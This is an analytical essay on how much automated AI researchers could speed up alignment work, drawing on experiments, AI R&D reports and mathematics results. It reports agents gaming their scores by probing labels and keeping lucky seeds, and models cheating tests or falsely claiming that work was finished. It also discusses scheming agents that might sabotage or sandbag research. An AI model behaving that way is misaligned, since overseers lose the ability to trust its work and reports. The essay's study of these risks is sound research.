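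In a simple version of the multiplicative model, the effort stock is H × A, where H is human expertise, measured by past researcher-years, and A is the amount of AI work. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

benefit = k ln H + k ln A + constant

The next human researcher-year is then worth k/H, no matter how much work AI does. Ten times as much AI work makes each human year produce ten times as much research, but each unit of research is worth a tenth as much. With H at 10,000, a human researcher-year is still worth k/10,000, a hundred times its value in the additive model.

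Even in the additive model, people can keep their value by improving the AI work. A human researcher-year that makes a million AI researcher-years 0.01% more useful adds the equivalent of 100 researcher-years to a stock about 100 times as large, so it is worth as much as before. Someone could easily do that by designing a better test for thousands of agents, but not by answering a narrow question that the agents would have answered anyway.

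Readers of the post disagreed about how to prepare. One doubted that supervision would be a bottleneck for long and preferred research on monitoring and controlling AI, which would let developers use stronger models without raising the chance of catastrophe. The post's author replied that nobody has a scientific way to estimate that chance, and that finding one would take fundamental research. Another reader said they got useful answers from language models only on questions they could almost answer already, because on other questions they couldn't spot the convincing wrong answers.

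### Experiments with automated researchers

Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship program have begun to measure what automated alignment researchers can do. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a problem that resembles people supervising AI smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, which often made mistakes. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The score was the share of the gap the agents closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct labels.

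Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and closed 23 percent of the gap. The agents, which worked separately but shared their findings, closed 97 percent in another five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, and Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

If the two people worked eight-hour days, and an agent's hour counts the same as a person's, total effort grew about eightfold while the remaining gap fell from 77 to 3 percent. Each doubling of effort removed about two-thirds of the remaining gap, compared with the 5 to 10 percent that people have assumed for catastrophic risk. The comparison is crude because agents and people work differently and the existing methods came from years of earlier research. Still, returns can evidently be very high on a well-defined problem that can be scored quickly and automatically.

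The gains were less reliable elsewhere. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another method worked on mathematics and failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They had tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's knowledge, and suspected it had not worked well enough.

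The agents also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct label. One trained models from many random starting points and kept the one that happened to score highest.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether agents could correct ten faults in AI models, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours inventing ways to retrain a small model. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on one processor. For all ten faults, the best method improved the model's score on a test the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

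Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours to propose methods for the same tests. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven faults that people chose, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy scores. The study's check for damage to other abilities was also loose. The retrained models passed it even though they became worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

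In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had already received some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 percent in simulated audits of its behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. This test is closer to the plan of using each generation to align the next, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so 65 percent may overstate how well the model behaves.

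Both experiments give some evidence about duplication. In the first, agents without assigned directions soon converged on a few approaches, while agents that each started from a different, loosely defined direction improved faster and finished with a higher score. In the second, 98 percent of the methods for one fault had the same basic design. Some of this repetition was useful, because the agents built on each other's versions, and scores kept rising even as the variety of methods declined slightly. In a single comparison, agents that could read each other's results closed 23 percent of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 17 percent for agents that couldn't.

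The second experiment gives little support to a multiplicative model in which people supply the ideas. Thirty runs that started from a human researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. People still chose the faults, inspected the tests by hand and wrote the rules against cheating. Wen and colleagues expect the design of such tests to become the main bottleneck as agents take over proposing and trying ideas.

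At $22 an hour, a 2,000-hour agent-year costs $44,000. If an agent's hour is worth a person's, multiplying a stock of 10,000 researcher-years a thousandfold would cost about $440 billion. The $1.85 billion that the funders on Manifund's list expected to give in 2026 would buy about 42,000 agent-years, enough to double the stock 2.4 times, which would leave 89 or 78 percent of the risk. Agents may become cheaper or achieve more per hour, but these experiments used small models, and experiments on the largest ones would cost far more.

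### Evidence from AI development and mathematics

AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research, so their progress is a useful guide to what automation can do. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating parts of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. If every change would take the same amount of human time without AI, and AI saves time only on the other 12 percent, the same people can make at most 14 percent more changes.

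Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at Google DeepMind, later sounded more optimistic. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. An interview is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, but the two statements may be compatible. Decrypt also reported that Google's index of its models' capabilities had kept rising at a steady rate. If AI research gets harder over time, as chip research did, keeping up that rate takes increasing effort, and AI may have supplied much of the increase.

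In mathematics, a large increase in effort has already produced many results. In October 2026, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt (Zvi Mowshowitz, *New Math from OpenAI*, 2026). The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, about 9 percent. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project reported that about 45 percent of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check (*...and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026).

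OpenAI could find the shape of the returns, which a single run can't show, by retrying the remaining problems with more computing power. If the difficulties of these problems are spread evenly over many factors of ten, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of a field, each tenfold increase in computing power should solve about the same number of additional problems. If that number rose each time, returns would be better than logarithmic.

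Such a large increase in effort is more useful in mathematics than in alignment for two reasons. A computer or an expert can check a proof without knowing how the author found it. Each solution also has value by itself, whereas solving 9 percent of the problems in AI safety might prevent little harm if avoiding catastrophe requires solving nearly all of them.

### Why alignment may be harder to automate

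In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith groups research by how people judge it. Some projects aim to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Others are like ordinary science, where experiments or mathematics can expose a mistake. A third kind, which Carlsmith calls conceptual research, includes much of philosophy and futurism. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing about it, and they often continue to disagree.

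The Anthropic experiments gave agents a numerical score to raise. But deciding whether a new system is safe enough to release is partly a conceptual problem, because developers can't put the system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests for honesty and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much that evidence reveals about the danger.

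Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated researchers could get this judgement badly wrong without intending to deceive anyone. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will mostly be ones that people don't notice. Agents can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that shows the model under test that it is being tested for scheming (covertly working towards hidden goals). Today's agents already make serious errors when a task is too hard. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the work in 29 percent of samples.

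Science usually corrects its errors eventually. Physicists widely believed in the ether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity led them to abandon it. But a mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the mistake.

Doing more research doesn't help much if all of it contains the same error. Suppose a dangerous system has a 20 percent chance of passing a safety test, a safe one always passes, and developers initially think a system is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If a system passes five independent tests, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 0.03 percent. If all five rely on the same mistaken assumption, so that any system that passes one will pass them all, the chance falls only to 17 percent, and more tests of the same kind won't lower it further.

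When studies share only some of their errors, their combined value follows the same formula as Amdahl's law, with s as the correlation between the errors of any two studies. At a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand studies is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Agents that share weights and training data may make more correlated errors than human researchers do.

Developers might respond by relying only on work that people have checked. If people could check 2 percent of a million AI researcher-years, the useful stock would rise from 10,000 to 30,000 researcher-years. Those 1.6 doublings would leave 92 or 85 percent of the risk. Someone who could check ten AI researcher-years in a year would then be worth k/3,000, more than three times the value of a researcher before the surge.

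Scheming agents would be harder to deal with. Carlsmith warns that they might sabotage alignment research or deliberately underperform at it. Good work in biology would then give little reason to trust the same agents' work on alignment, because they might underperform only where it served their aims. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that reran the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

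There may also be too little time or computing power to use automated researchers well. Carlsmith considers these shortages extremely serious, and adds that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work to train agents on. Slow experiments would make the shortages worse. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when each takes half an hour, but some faults may appear only after a system has worked on a task for days, and a five-day test takes 240 times as long. For this reason, Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

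### Reasons to expect faster progress

Despite these dangers, Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating alignment research safely. Much of the research is experimental, and people have a good record of judging experimental science. Alignment researchers can also examine the inside of a model, and they can repeat experiments much faster than biologists can. The first automated researchers need only match the best human experts, so people don't yet have to judge the work of a superintelligence.

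Automated experiments could then improve the methods for checking conceptual work. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialties could use the AI to reproduce them. If a checking method helped those physicists tell right answers from wrong ones, it might also help people judge alignment research they don't fully understand. Bowkis and colleagues agree that such methods are among the best options, but point out that existing ones, such as debate between AI systems, have no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share errors.

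Returns to reasoning might also be better than logarithmic. The simplest way to use more computing power is to generate many plans and choose the best. As in Jones's model of drawing ideas from a pool, the returns depend on how quality is distributed. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 plans is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so returns are worse than logarithmic. If it follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 2, generating a thousand times as many plans makes the best one about 32 times as good.

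But someone has to recognise the best plan. Choosing at random from a million plans is no better than choosing at random from ten. High returns therefore depend on the ability to judge research, which is where the alignment field is weakest.

An AI can also use extra computing power to think further ahead. If a plan is a series of choices with ten options each, searching a thousand times as many plans reaches only three choices further. An AI that could rule out eight of the ten options at each point would get ten choices further. If every choice adds the same value, returns are still logarithmic, but k is more than three times as large. Returns grow faster than logarithmically if later choices add more than earlier ones, perhaps because one discovery makes several others possible. They would be linear if two options were left at each point and each choice were worth twice as much as the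 one before.

In early data from reasoning models, accuracy appears to rise with the logarithm of computing power. OpenAI's 2024 chart for o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on a mathematics competition rising from about 20 to 80 percent as computing power per problem increased 100-fold. The points lie close to a straight line when computing power is plotted on a logarithmic scale, and each doubling adds about 9 percentage points. But the chart covers only one model, and developers keep replacing their models with better ones. If a later model can find solutions that no number of human researchers would have found, counting its work in researcher-years will understate what it can do.
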